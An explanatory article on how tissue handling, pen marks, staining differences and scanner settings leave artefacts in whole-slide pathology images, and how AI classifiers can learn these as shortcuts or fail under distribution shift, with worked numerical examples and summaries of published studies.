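# How slide preparation and scanning mislead AI models in digital pathology

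## What happens to tissue between the patient and the image file?

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue and cells. For more than a century, pathologists have mainly used a light microscope to examine thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides. In digital pathology, a scanner turns the entire slide into one very large picture, called a whole-slide image, which the pathologist reads on a monitor. These images also serve as training data for machine-learning models that detect cancer, grade it or predict how a patient will fare.

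Much of what these images show comes from handling, marking, staining or scanning the tissue and not from the disease. These features are called artefacts, and they enter at every step. Pathologists learn to ignore them, but models may not. A model can fail because the images it is used on differ from its training images (distribution shift). It can also learn to rely on an artefact that happened to accompany the diagnosis in training (a shortcut).

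### From the patient to the glass slide

To take a small biopsy, a doctor removes a piece of tissue from a suspicious area. *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, an introduction for computer scientists by Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), explains that the instruments crush some cells and burn others. Tissue without a blood supply also starts to break down quickly, so staff put it into a formaldehyde solution. This step, called fixation, links the proteins to one another, which preserves the structure and makes the tissue firm enough to cut. If fixation is too short, the cells lose their shape.

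The next step is grossing, in which a pathologist examines the specimen with the naked eye and chooses the parts to slice. The pathologist may ink the cut edges of a larger specimen so that the surgical margin is recognisable on the finished slide. This ink stays on the tissue itself, unlike the pen marks that people later make on the glass.

Technicians then draw the water out of the tissue with alcohol and xylene, soak it in paraffin wax and let the wax harden into a block around it. How the tissue lies in the block determines the plane of every later image. Bits of the sponge or paper that held a tiny biopsy in place can also stay in the block and show up in the scan.

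A slicing machine called a microtome cuts sections 2 to 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) thick from the block. The tissue can fold when the technician floats the sections on warm water and picks them up on glass. Inoue and Yagi (2020), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, compared sections of different thickness that went through the same staining machine together and found that the thicker ones came out darker, with less clear detail. They put the usual thickness at 3 to 4 microns in Japan and 4 to 5 in the United States, but these are targets, and laboratories seldom measure the actual thickness.

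Unstained sections are nearly transparent, so laboratories stain them. The routine stain is haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. Every laboratory uses it, but the results look very different from one laboratory to another. For *Staining normalization in histopathology* (2026), Khan, Härkönen and colleagues sent sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries for routine H&E staining, and held the other influences on appearance constant. The colours varied drastically, and the staining must be the cause because the tissue was the same.

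Colour also drifts within a single laboratory. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) put slides carrying a stain-absorbing film through three staining machines of the same model, running the same protocol. Stain uptake varied by 6 to 9% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) among slides stained at the same time in one machine, and by 23 to 30% over five working days. The film probably exaggerates the variation, because its colour varied more than that of liver tissue stained alongside it in a separate comparison. But both machine tests used the same film, so it hardly explains why the variation was greater across days. In an earlier experiment by Gray and colleagues, cited by Inoue and Yagi, the ratio of the two dyes in identical tissue differed by an average of 0.47% between slides stained on the same day and 8.32% between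 slides stained on different days.

*Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026) attributes differences in stain colour partly to stain solutions degrading with time and temperature, and partly to individual pathologists preferring different balances of blue and pink.

Finally, a technician or a machine glues a thin cover over the section. Air bubbles can form in the glue, and tissue that sticks out beyond the cover looks dark and blurred. A label at one end of the slide carries the case details, often with a bar code, and some scanners save a picture of the label along with the image of the tissue.

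In the traditional workflow, the slide now goes to a pathologist, who starts at low magnification to see the overall architecture, then moves up to 20× or 40× to inspect single cells, adjusting the focus throughout. Many pathologists also mark areas of interest on the glass with a pen.

### How a slide scanner works

A slide scanner is essentially a microscope with a motorised stage, a digital camera, and software that does the focusing instead of a person. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices, goes through the parts one by one in its *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016).

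Many scanners first take a quick low-resolution picture to locate the tissue, a step that *Improving the visualization and detection of tissue folds in whole slide images* (2010) already describes. They then skip the blank glass to save time and storage, so the FDA asks manufacturers to show that their scanners don't miss any tissue.

A lamp and a condenser lens light the slide from one side, and an objective lens on the other side forms the image. The lamp's brightness and colour spectrum change during a working day and over the life of the machine. The objective's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects, sets the finest detail it can resolve. A wider aperture resolves finer detail but keeps a thinner layer in focus, as *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (2026) notes, so the sharpest lenses are also the most sensitive to focusing errors.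 A sensor behind colour filters then converts the light into red, green and blue values.

Tissue is not flat, and focusing at every position would take too long, so most scanners find the best height at a sample of points and estimate the rest to make a focus map of the slide. On the scanner in *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging* (2013), each point took 2.8 seconds, so a hundred points would have added nearly five minutes to a scan that otherwise took only a few. Newer machines are faster, but using more focus points still lengthens the scan. A fold or a speck of dirt at a focus point can also leave the tissue around it blurred.

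The stage moves the slide in steps smaller than a micron while the camera captures either square tiles or long strips. Neighbouring images overlap, and software matches the texture in the overlap to align and stitch them. Tile scanners can leave visible seams, or cut a cell in two and misalign the halves. Strip scanners leave fewer seams but sometimes produce bands along the direction of travel. Where the overlap has little texture, the software can misalign the images without a human reader noticing.

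Software also evens out the illumination and sets the white balance, which determines which raw sensor values count as colourless. Inoue and Yagi write that each manufacturer has its own private colour algorithm, and that one slide can look different even on two models from the same company. Some scanners can also sharpen the image. The acquisition settings in *A novel method for automated crystal visualization and quantification* (2023), a study of mouse kidneys, include an unsharp mask, a filter that exaggerates the contrast at edges. If a scanner applies such a filter before saving, the file contains no unsharpened version. The FDA mentions sharpening only as a function of viewing software, which does not change the stored file.

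Magnification is a poor guide to how large things appear in the image file, because pixel size, the width of tissue that one pixel covers, can vary between scans at the same nominal magnification. The survey *Computational pathology* (2024) gives typical pixel sizes of about 0.5 microns at 20× and 0.25 at 40×. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* (2026) combines four patient cohorts, all nominally scanned at 20×, with pixel sizes from 0.4533 to 0.5 microns. A nucleus 10 microns wide spans about 22 pixels at the smallest pixel size and 20 at the largest, so it covers about a fifth more pixels in total at the smallest. If a model has learned nuclear size in pixels, nuclei would register as slightly larger in every patient scanned at the smallest pixel size.

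A large section scanned at 40× can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side. An image that size has ten billion pixels and takes up about 30 gigabytes at one byte per colour, so nearly everyone compresses the scans. JPEG, the most familiar method, divides the picture into small blocks and discards fine variation within each one. The quality setting determines how much detail is lost, but it often isn't recorded. For three of the four liver cohorts, the level of JPEG compression is unknown. The file usually stores the image as a pyramid, with the full-resolution scan at the base and progressively smaller copies above it, so a viewer can zoom as in an online map and a model can work at whichever level suits its task.

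### What each stage leaves behind

Many traces vary at more than one level. The third column gives the main ones.

| Stage | Trace in the image | Varies by | Why a human reader discounts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Crushed or burnt cells | Slide | Instrument damage has a familiar look, and intact tissue often lies beside it |
| Fixation | Poorly preserved cells | Slide, batch, laboratory | Healthy cells nearby look just as poor |
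| Grossing | Ink on the edge of the tissue | Slide, laboratory | The reader knows that it marks the surgical margin |
| Embedding | Awkward plane of cut, bits of sponge or paper | Slide, laboratory | Foreign material does not resemble tissue |
| Cutting | Folds, darker or paler sections | Slide, laboratory | A fold is obvious, and a new section can replace a bad one |
| H&E staining | Overall shade, balance of blue and pink | Batch, laboratory | The eye adapts and compares nuclei with their surroundings |
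| Coverslipping | Bubbles, blurred tissue beyond the cover | Slide, batch | The reader moves on, or asks for a new cover |
| Labelling | Text or bar code at the end of the slide | Slide, laboratory | It lies away from the tissue |
| Microscope reading | Pen dots, lines and outlines | Slide, laboratory | The reader knows that a colleague drew them |
| Scanning: light and colour | Colour cast, brightness, contrast | Scanner | The eye adapts within moments |
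| Scanning: focus and stitching | Blurred patches, seams, bands | Slide, scanner | The fault is usually visible, and the slide can go back for a new scan |
| Compression and storage | Lost fine detail, different pixel size | Laboratory, scanner | The change is usually too slight to notice |

Traces that vary from slide to slide mostly occur at random. Pen marks are an important exception, because people do not place them at random. A stain shade or a scanner's colour appears on every slide from one site, so it correlates with whatever else distinguishes that site's patients.

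People's ability to discount this variation is less certain than pathologists tend to assume. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* (2026), which concerns a stain for a breast-cancer protein, describes three scanners that differed in colour, density and noise, and adds that such differences generally do not hinder pathologists. Dunn and colleagues likewise say that human vision compensates for stain variation, but they concede that detailed evidence on the clinical risk is lacking. An experiment on monitors hints that compensating may slow readers down. Krupinski and colleagues, whose work Inoue and Yagi summarise, found that readers were as accurate on an uncalibrated display as on a calibrated one, but took 6.3 seconds per diagnosis instead of 4.9.

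### Why slides made for the microscope are a poor fit for scanning

Slide faults mattered less when pathologists worked at a microscope, because someone could correct them. *Advancing Tumor Budding Detection With Fourier Ptychography Microscopy* (2025) notes that pen marks hide the cells beneath them, so a pathologist has to clean the glass to see those cells. The pathologist can fix blur by turning the focus knob. According to *Using digital pathology to standardize and automate histological evaluations of environmental samples* (2025), a microscope user can adjust the lighting while viewing, whereas a scanner operator may notice a lighting fault only after the scans are complete. If a section is very poor, the laboratory can usually replace the coverslip or cut another section from the block.

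A scan fixes the slide in one state, with whatever ink, focus and staining it had that day. Dammak and colleagues tell developers that a small inconvenience in the clinic can make an algorithm fail outright, because the algorithm has to work with the file it gets and has no way to obtain a better sample.

When a slide is scanned can also affect whether the image includes pathologists' marks. *A Survival Guide for the Rapid Transition to a Fully Digital Workflow* (2021) describes the change at Caltagirone in Sicily. Before it, slides went from the technician to the pathologist and then to the archive. Afterwards, they went straight to the scanner after coverslipping and drying, before any pathologist could write on them. A laboratory that scans its archive, however, also captures any marks left by earlier readers.

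Researchers still need archived slides because some diseases, such as prostate cancer, develop so slowly that only old slides come with a known outcome. In *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, Haghighat, Browning and colleagues (2022) studied such a collection in Oxford, scanned years after the slides were made. They found faded stain, dirt, bubbles and coverslips that had come loose as the glue failed. Based on pathologists' scores, 9% of 107 slides from the old collection were unusable for diagnosis, compared with 2% of 91 recent ones. The size of this difference is uncertain because it rests on about ten unusable old slides and two recent ones, but its direction is as expected.

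The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive used in many studies in this field, combines slide images from many institutions with clinical and genetic data on the same patients. Haghighat and colleagues warn that its slides vary in preparation and quality. The images can also carry a site signature, a combination of traces from which a model can identify the hospital or laboratory that a slide came from.

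Pen marks can end up in a training set if nobody cleans the slides before scanning. When the Oxford group ran its quality-control software on 449 prostate slides from TCGA, it flagged far more miscellaneous artefacts than in the Oxford collection. The researchers checked the images and found that many of the unusable regions were pen ink. The Oxford slides had hardly any because staff had cleaned the glass before scanning so that the scanner would focus on the tissue instead of the ink.

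### How a model turns a slide into a prediction

Whole-slide images are too large for most neural networks to process in one piece, so the usual procedure begins by discarding the background. A simple method picks the brightness threshold that best separates dark pixels from light ones and keeps the dark ones as tissue. It can mistake fat and other pale tissue for background, and it keeps dark pen strokes as tissue unless a colour rule or a trained detector removes them.

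Software then cuts the remaining area into tiles. A slide measuring 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, including background, would yield about 9,500 tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. An encoder, a network already trained on many images, turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. Increasingly, this encoder is a foundation model that its developers pretrained on large numbers of slides without diagnostic labels and that others reuse for many tasks.

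What remains is to get from thousands of embeddings to one answer. The label typically comes from the pathology report and applies to the whole slide or even the whole patient: cancer or no cancer, say, with no indication of where. Giving that label to every tile would be wrong, since most tiles from a cancer patient may show normal tissue. Multiple-instance learning avoids this by treating the slide as a bag of tiles with a single label. In a common version the model pools the embeddings into a weighted average,

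z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

where hᵢ is the embedding of tile i, and the weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. A small network computes each weight from the tile embeddings, and a classifier turns z into the prediction. Training adjusts the weighting network and the classifier together, so that predictions match the slide labels.

The weights matter because tumours can be small. Suppose 50 tiles out of 5,000 contain cancer. In a plain average they make up 1% of z, and their signal may be too weak to detect. With learned weights they can make up most of z, and nobody has to outline the tumour by hand. But training favours weight on any tile that helps to separate the labels. If 50 tiles with pen ink separate the labels as well as 50 tiles with tumour, the weight can go to the ink tiles.

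## How does a trace of the workflow become a shortcut?

A model that gives weight to tiles that contain ink can score well as long as ink and cancer occur together. Whether they do depends on laboratory practice, which differs between hospitals and changes over time.

### Distribution shift, confounder and shortcut

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it gets in use. The images can change while the patients stay the same, as when a laboratory buys a new scanner. The patients can change, as when a screening clinic with few cancers adopts a model from a cancer centre. The link between a trace and the diagnosis can also change, as when a laboratory starts scanning slides before pathologists mark them.

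A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. In pathology, the hospital can be a confounder. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a public collection of healthy tissue and breast-cancer metastases. The two hospitals' images differ visibly in colour, and the colour correlates with cancer. The study suggests that this could happen in practice if one hospital mainly did preventive examinations, so that most of its slides showed healthy tissue. The hospital would then influence both the colour of the images, through its stain and scanner, and the share that show cancer. A model that learned to predict cancer from the colour would be distinguishing between the hospitals' laboratory equipment.

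Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, here the colour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping the word for the common cause.

Pen ink can predict cancer without a confounder. A pathologist sees a tumour and marks it, so the cancer causes the ink mark. The survey also covers this case, in which A causes B, B causes C, and C predicts B only until someone interferes with C. If a technician wipes the ink off the glass, the cancer is still there, but the ink no longer predicts it.

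A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the intended reason, so it stops working when the correlation changes. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Stain colour is a shortcut for a model that detects cancer, but a model that checks stain quality should use it.

### Why training picks up ink

A classifier usually learns by minimising its average error on the training slides. A common measure of that error is the cross-entropy loss,

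L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where n is the number of slides, yᵢ is 1 if slide i shows cancer and 0 if it is benign, and pᵢ is the model's probability of cancer. The formula contains labels and probabilities, and nothing about where the probabilities come from. Any feature that lowers L helps, whether it comes from a tumour or a felt-tip pen.

An example with invented numbers shows how much ink can help a model identify cancer slides. A laboratory has 500 cancer slides and 500 benign ones, with ink on 60% of the cancer slides and 5% of the benign ones.

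| | Cancer slides | Benign slides | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| No ink | 200 | 475 | 30% |

A rule that labels every inked slide as cancer finds 300 of the 500 cancers (60% sensitivity) and correctly labels 475 of the 500 benign slides as benign (95% specificity). It gets 77.5% of all slides right without using any information from the tissue. Using the ink also lowers the loss, from L = 0.693 when every slide is given a cancer probability of 0.5 to L = 0.498 when inked slides are given 0.92 and the others 0.30.

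Training reaches such a solution in small steps. In a simple logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, each step changes the weight on ink in proportion to the sum of yᵢ − pᵢ over the inked slides. If every probability starts at 0.5, the 300 inked cancer slides contribute +0.5 each and the 25 inked benign slides −0.5 each. The total is +137.5, so the weight on ink goes up.

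If the tissue features already gave correct and nearly certain answers, these differences would be close to zero and ink would gain little weight. Ink therefore gains the most weight when the tissue is hard to read. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. A small tumour among thousands of normal tiles is plausibly a noisier feature in this sense than bright ink.

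The process can also work in reverse. Once the ink has raised the predicted probability of cancer for an inked cancer slide to 0.92, the prediction is only 0.08 below the correct label of 1, so the model learns little from that slide about what tumours look like.

Collecting more slides in the same way would not help. Training on ten thousand slides with the same proportions of ink would favour the same weight, only estimated more precisely. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that very large datasets still contain systematic biases.

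### What ink does to the score of one slide

The effect on a single slide is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 0.5, positive values favour cancer, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Suppose that ink is independent of the tissue's appearance among the cancer slides, and also among the benign ones. Since half the slides show cancer, the best possible model for this training set then computes

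log-odds of cancer = tissue evidence + ink evidence

Ink adds ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.485 to the log-odds of cancer. The absence of ink adds ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.865, which is mild evidence against cancer because most cancer slides in this laboratory carry ink.

A cancer slide with tissue evidence of +0.5 in log-odds has a cancer probability of 0.62 from the tissue alone. Ink raises the probability to 0.95. The absence of ink subtracts 0.865 from the log-odds, which lowers them to −0.365 and the probability to 0.41. At a hospital that scans before marking, no slide has ink, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 misses this cancer and every other cancer with tissue evidence between 0 and 0.865 (tissue probabilities from 0.50 to 0.70). Benign slides lose the same 0.865, so false alarms become rarer, and a hospital that mostly watched for false alarms might think the model was doing well.

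The model makes the opposite error at a hospital where pathologists put a dot on every slide they have read. There, the dot raises the probability for a benign slide with tissue evidence of −2 from 0.12 to 0.62. Real networks may not combine evidence this neatly, and only experiments can show how strongly they respond to ink.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually test a model on slides they set aside before training. If they pick 200 of the 1,000 slides at random, about 60 of the 100 cancer slides and 5 of the 100 benign slides will probably have ink. The ink rule will again be right about 77.5% of the time. Using ink raises the test score for the same reason it lowered the training loss, so a developer who chooses between models by test score will tend to choose one that uses ink.

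Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars and moons apart. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new images with the same layout, but it would have done so with any of the three rules. When the researchers changed the positions, it dropped to random guessing, so it had learned position.

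In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from an online COVID-19 collection, which contained both positive and negative cases. A classifier built on a pretrained encoder reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images in the online collection as COVID-19, a difference that the overall score doesn't show. The researchers traced part of the problem to text printed on the X-rays, which the encoder used to assess how similar images were.

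Random splits can also inflate a pathology model's test results when slides from one patient are separated. A prostate biopsy commonly yields 10 to 12 tissue cores, which may be spread over several slides. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) warns that if developers split by slide, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can then exploit features peculiar to that patient. Splitting by patient prevents this but does not remove the ink correlation. Holding out whole hospitals is a harder test, but it still does not detect reliance on marking habits that the hospitals share.

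### Three kinds of failure

When a model does badly at a new hospital, a shortcut is only one possible reason.

In the ink example, the model fails because the correlation it learned as a shortcut no longer holds, even though the tissue is as readable as before.

A degraded image can cause errors without any shortcut, because blur, a fold or a pen stroke across the cells removes tissue evidence. A cancer's tissue evidence might drop from +2 to nearly 0, whatever correlations the training set contained. Ink can therefore mislead a model when it lies beside the tumour, or hide the tumour when it lies on top. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* argues that models should be able to withhold a prediction when a slide is too noisy, but notes that little research exists on how to build such models.

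The third possibility is that scores shift across a fixed decision threshold. Suppose a new scanner's colours lower the log-odds of every slide by 0.6. If the threshold is 0, a cancer at +0.5 drops to −0.1, and the model misses it. The AUC does not change, because the slides stay in the same order. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

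Real scanners can have a similar effect. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 384 breast-cancer slides on five scanners, which rules out differences in tissue and staining as causes of any shift. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the predicted probabilities for the same slide shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, so a fixed threshold can give a different sensitivity and specificity on each scanner.

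Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured how much of the performance lost on a new scanner comes from the threshold. They trained small networks to separate dividing cells from lookalikes, and tested them on a scanner missing from the training data. On one scanner, a network called 21% of the cells dividing when the true share was 35%. For each new scanner, the researchers then added a single number to all the log-odds, which cannot change how the cells are ranked. This raised the average F1 over three scanners from 0.725 to 0.762. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. A threshold chosen with the new scanner's own labels did no better, so the correction recovered essentially all that a better threshold could. But each scanner had its own 50 cases, so differences between the cases,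 rather than the scanners, may account for some of the original shift.

Few studies would detect such a failure. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies from across medical imaging. Only 10 reported on uncertainty or on probability calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

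The three kinds can overlap. At the hospital without ink, every slide loses 0.865, so lowering the threshold to a probability of 0.30 would restore the decisions that the tissue evidence alone supports. This would not work at a hospital where only some slides carry ink. Kauffmann and colleagues found an example of overlap in factory images. Their defect detector relied partly on irrelevant fine detail, and resizing software that improved the image quality also smoothed that detail away. The scores fell, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

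### Four claims that need separate evidence

Phuntsho and colleagues distinguish between a correlation in the data, information that someone can read out of an embedding, and a cue that a prediction actually relies on. Adding the consequences for patients elsewhere gives four claims about any trace of the workflow:

1. The trace is in the image.
2. The embedding encodes it.
3. The prediction uses it.
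4. It causes errors at a new site.

Inspecting or measuring the images can show that a trace is present. Counting how often it occurs with each diagnosis then shows whether a model could use it as a shortcut.

Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether an embedding encodes the trace. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict, say, the scanner from the embedding. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model that makes the diagnosis may ignore it. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood-cell images, found that the scanner was so easy to predict from the embeddings that the probe's success could not explain which encoder held up best on other scanners.

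Showing that a prediction uses the trace requires an intervention. Researchers can alter the trace while leaving the tissue unchanged, or they can alter the correlation between the trace and the diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, using skin, breast and lung slides. For each of four datasets, they took slides from two hospitals and built training sets of constant size in which the association between hospital and diagnosis rose in steps from none to complete. The test slides never had this association. Accuracy fell as the association rose, though two of the six foundation models stayed notably robust on one of the breast datasets. They did not retrain the foundation models, so the embeddings of any given slide held the same hospital information throughout. The downstream model, the smaller one that makes the diagnosis,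 changed in how much it relied on that information.

The blood-cell study instead edited the embeddings, removing the directions that separated the scanners, and then retrained the classifier. This raised F1 on other scanners by 0.063 on average without reducing performance on the original data. The result suggests that the classifier had partly relied on scanner information, but the gain was close to zero for one encoder, so how much it relied on this information varied by encoder.

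A model's use of a trace does not by itself show that it will cause harm at a new site. Carretero and colleagues tested on slides from the same two hospitals that supplied the training slides, and complete association is an extreme case. The evidence on errors is mixed. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 20 foundation models with data from 34 medical centres and found that embeddings sensitive to technical features can cause major diagnostic errors. But *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that several foundation models were fairly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner in soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

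A model can make errors at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. The hospital may have blurrier scans, a scanner that shifts the model's scores, or more difficult cases.

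## Do models learn the marks that people leave on slides?

Two experiments on skin-cancer classifiers show that a mark next to a lesion can change the classifier's diagnosis. In one of them, the mark changed the diagnosis for most of the cancers. In pathology, researchers have found ink more often on slides with one diagnosis than on others, but the evidence that the ink changed a model's predictions is much weaker.

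### Why pathologists draw on the glass

Many outlines on glass slides are instructions to a colleague. According to Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming an annotation hurdle*, pathologists routinely circle a tumour that needs genetic testing so that the laboratory samples the right part of the tissue. Pathologists also mark where a cancer begins and ends to measure its length. *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (Maleki, Afshari and colleagues, 2020) reports that marks also serve as teaching and diagnostic hints. It describes letters, circles, arrows and dots in several colours and degrees of transparency, some of which run across the tissue.

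For all of these purposes, people put the ink near tissue that matters for diagnosis. Lucassen, Blokx and Veta (2024), in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, therefore consider ink more likely to cause bias than dust or air bubbles, which land at random.

Maleki and colleagues argue that software can usually discard the inked area without losing much, because pathologists tend not to mark over the tissue they want to show. That seems reasonable, but this habit also means that the ink often lies beside the tumour, where a single tile can contain both.

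One paper estimates that about 12% of the slides in TCGA, the public archive, carry ink. It doesn't give the count behind this figure, so the figure is best treated as rough. The figure also doesn't show how the ink is distributed across diagnoses, which matters more for a model than the overall share.

Newer collections contain ink too. Walhagen, Röbeck and colleagues (2020) released *Spear Prostate Biopsy 2020 (SPROB20)*, a collection of 2,611 scanned prostate biopsies, about 35% of them with cancer. Ink from the clinical workflow is visible in the macro images (overview pictures of the slides).

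### When the ink is the label

Researchers in Stockholm used the ink on purpose. In STHLM3, a large study of prostate-cancer diagnosis in men aged 50 to 69, a single pathologist graded all the biopsy cores and outlined the cancer on them with a marker pen. Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues (2019) scanned 8,313 of these cores from 1,222 men for *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence*. The pathology report gave a diagnosis for each core, and the pen marks showed where the cancer was, so nobody had to redraw thousands of outlines on a screen.

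The pathologist had drawn beside the tissue, so the software could separate the ink from the tissue. It used a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, to find both. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (Ji, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), which built on the same system, describes the next steps. The software mapped the tissue and the ink separately, then projected the ink onto the adjacent tissue. It labelled the tissue there as cancerous and the rest as benign. It then cut the tissue into tiles about 540 microns wide and labelled them from the resulting map.

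The ink may also get into the tiles. Ji and colleagues kept any tile that was at least 50% tissue, so up to half of a tile could be bare glass, where the pathologist had drawn. If the ink stayed visible there, nearly every inked tile would be labeled as cancer, because the software had derived the cancer label from the ink. A network could then do very well in training by detecting pen strokes.

To prevent this, the software has to blank out the ink in every tile, including the faint edges of the stroke and any ink on the tissue. It should also fill the ink and the bare glass with the same colour. If it painted only the ink black, the black area would have the shape of the pen stroke and reveal the label just as well. Ji and colleagues mention reapplying the tissue masks after one of their recolouring steps, which implies that they had already blanked out everything except tissue.

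Blur is harder to deal with. If the scanner focuses on the ink and blurs the tissue next to it, the blur will remain after the software masks the ink, and it will be more common near cancer.

Ström and colleagues' system separated cancerous from benign cores with an AUC of 0.997 on 1,631 cores from men it had not trained on. This result can't rule out that ink leaked into the tiles, because the same pathologist had outlined the cancer on those cores too.

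The grading results are more reassuring. The researchers compared the system with 23 specialists on another 87 cores, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect. The system's average kappa was 0.62, within the specialists' range of 0.60 to 0.73. The pen outlines marked cancer of any grade in the same way, so leaked ink would have helped little to choose between grades, and the system must have learned a good deal from the tissue, at least for grading.

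Pen outlines also make imprecise labels, because an outlined region can mix benign and malignant glands of different grades. Ström and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They chose a tile size large enough to show whole glands but small enough to limit such mixtures, and they trained the grading networks only on cores in which all the cancer had the same growth pattern.

Schüffler and colleagues applied the same idea to pen outlines around tumours. Their software finds the pen line, closes small gaps in it, fills the enclosed area and keeps the tissue inside. They compared its results on 319 slides with outlines that a pathologist had drawn on a screen. The median Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of both areas, was 0.942, where 1 is a perfect match. The software took 15 minutes to process all the slides, while drawing the outlines on a screen took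 5 hours.

The extracted regions can only be as precise as the pen line, which someone drew by hand on a small glass slide. A line around a tumour also often crosses tissue, so anyone training a model on these regions has to watch for ink in the tiles along the border.

### Ink on only one kind of tumour

Ink is more troubling when it gets into the training images by accident. In *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, Hellmann, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish three nerve tumours: neurofibroma, schwannoma, and a rare hybrid that contains areas of both. They had 115 tumours, 29 of them hybrids. Their best models reached an AUC of 1.00 in cross-validation, where each part of the data is used in turn as the test set.

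The training images contained two conspicuous artefacts that were unevenly spread across the groups. Pen marks remained in the hybrid group because the researchers had not cropped those slides closely enough. Staircase artefacts (jagged, step-shaped edges) affected a disproportionate share of the schwannoma tiles, because these samples were smaller and more of their tiles lay at the border. A model could therefore have used ink as a sign of a hybrid and jagged edges as a sign of a schwannoma.

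The jagged edges may come from the software that prepared the images. It cut the tissue out of each slide and set everything around it to black, which could easily leave a stepped border. Even without ink, the images of the hybrids were prepared somewhat differently from the others, because the researchers used one program to select tumour areas in neurofibromas and schwannomas and another for the hybrids.

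Hellmann and colleagues also set aside 17 hybrid slides from another centre and scanner for testing. These slides had blur and local scanning faults instead of the artefacts in the training set. One classifier, the best of its type in cross-validation, recognised only about 39% of them. The researchers describe the mismatch in artefacts as a key driver of the loss in performance. It may well be, but the centre and scanner also changed, and the study design can't separate their effects from that of the artefacts.

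A different model recognised 96% of the test slides, but all 17 slides showed hybrids, so a model that called every tumour a hybrid would have scored 100%.

Some evidence suggests that the models did not depend on the ink. The researchers report that attention maps, which show the tiles that received the most weight, highlighted relevant tissue rather than artefacts. They also left the hybrid class out of one training step to reduce the influence of its artefacts. But they did not test the same slides with the ink removed, so it remains unclear whether the predictions used the ink, which was associated with the diagnosis.

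### Ink that probably did no harm

*Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma using graph-transformer* (Yacob, Siarov and colleagues, 2023) used 1,832 slides of skin from 479 excisions in Gothenburg. Before the slides were scanned, someone had written the letter B and a number in ink on each one to show which slides came from the same tumour. Some of these marks were as large as the tissue. The model had to detect basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and grade how aggressive it was.

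The researchers give two reasons why the writing did not affect their model. They split the data by patient, so the numbers on the test slides were new to the model. The software that cut the slides into tiles also did not treat the writing as tissue, so it left the writing out of the training tiles.

Splitting by patient stops a model from using memorised numbers to do better on the test set, but it doesn't stop the model from using a general difference between the marks on cancer slides and those on healthy ones. The makeup of the dataset supports a better argument than the one the researchers make. Only four excisions had no tumour slide, and none of those four had more than 18 slides. At least 673 of the 745 healthy slides therefore came from an excision that also had a tumour slide, and carried the same number as that slide. Neither the presence of writing nor the number itself could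 do much to separate cancer from healthy skin.

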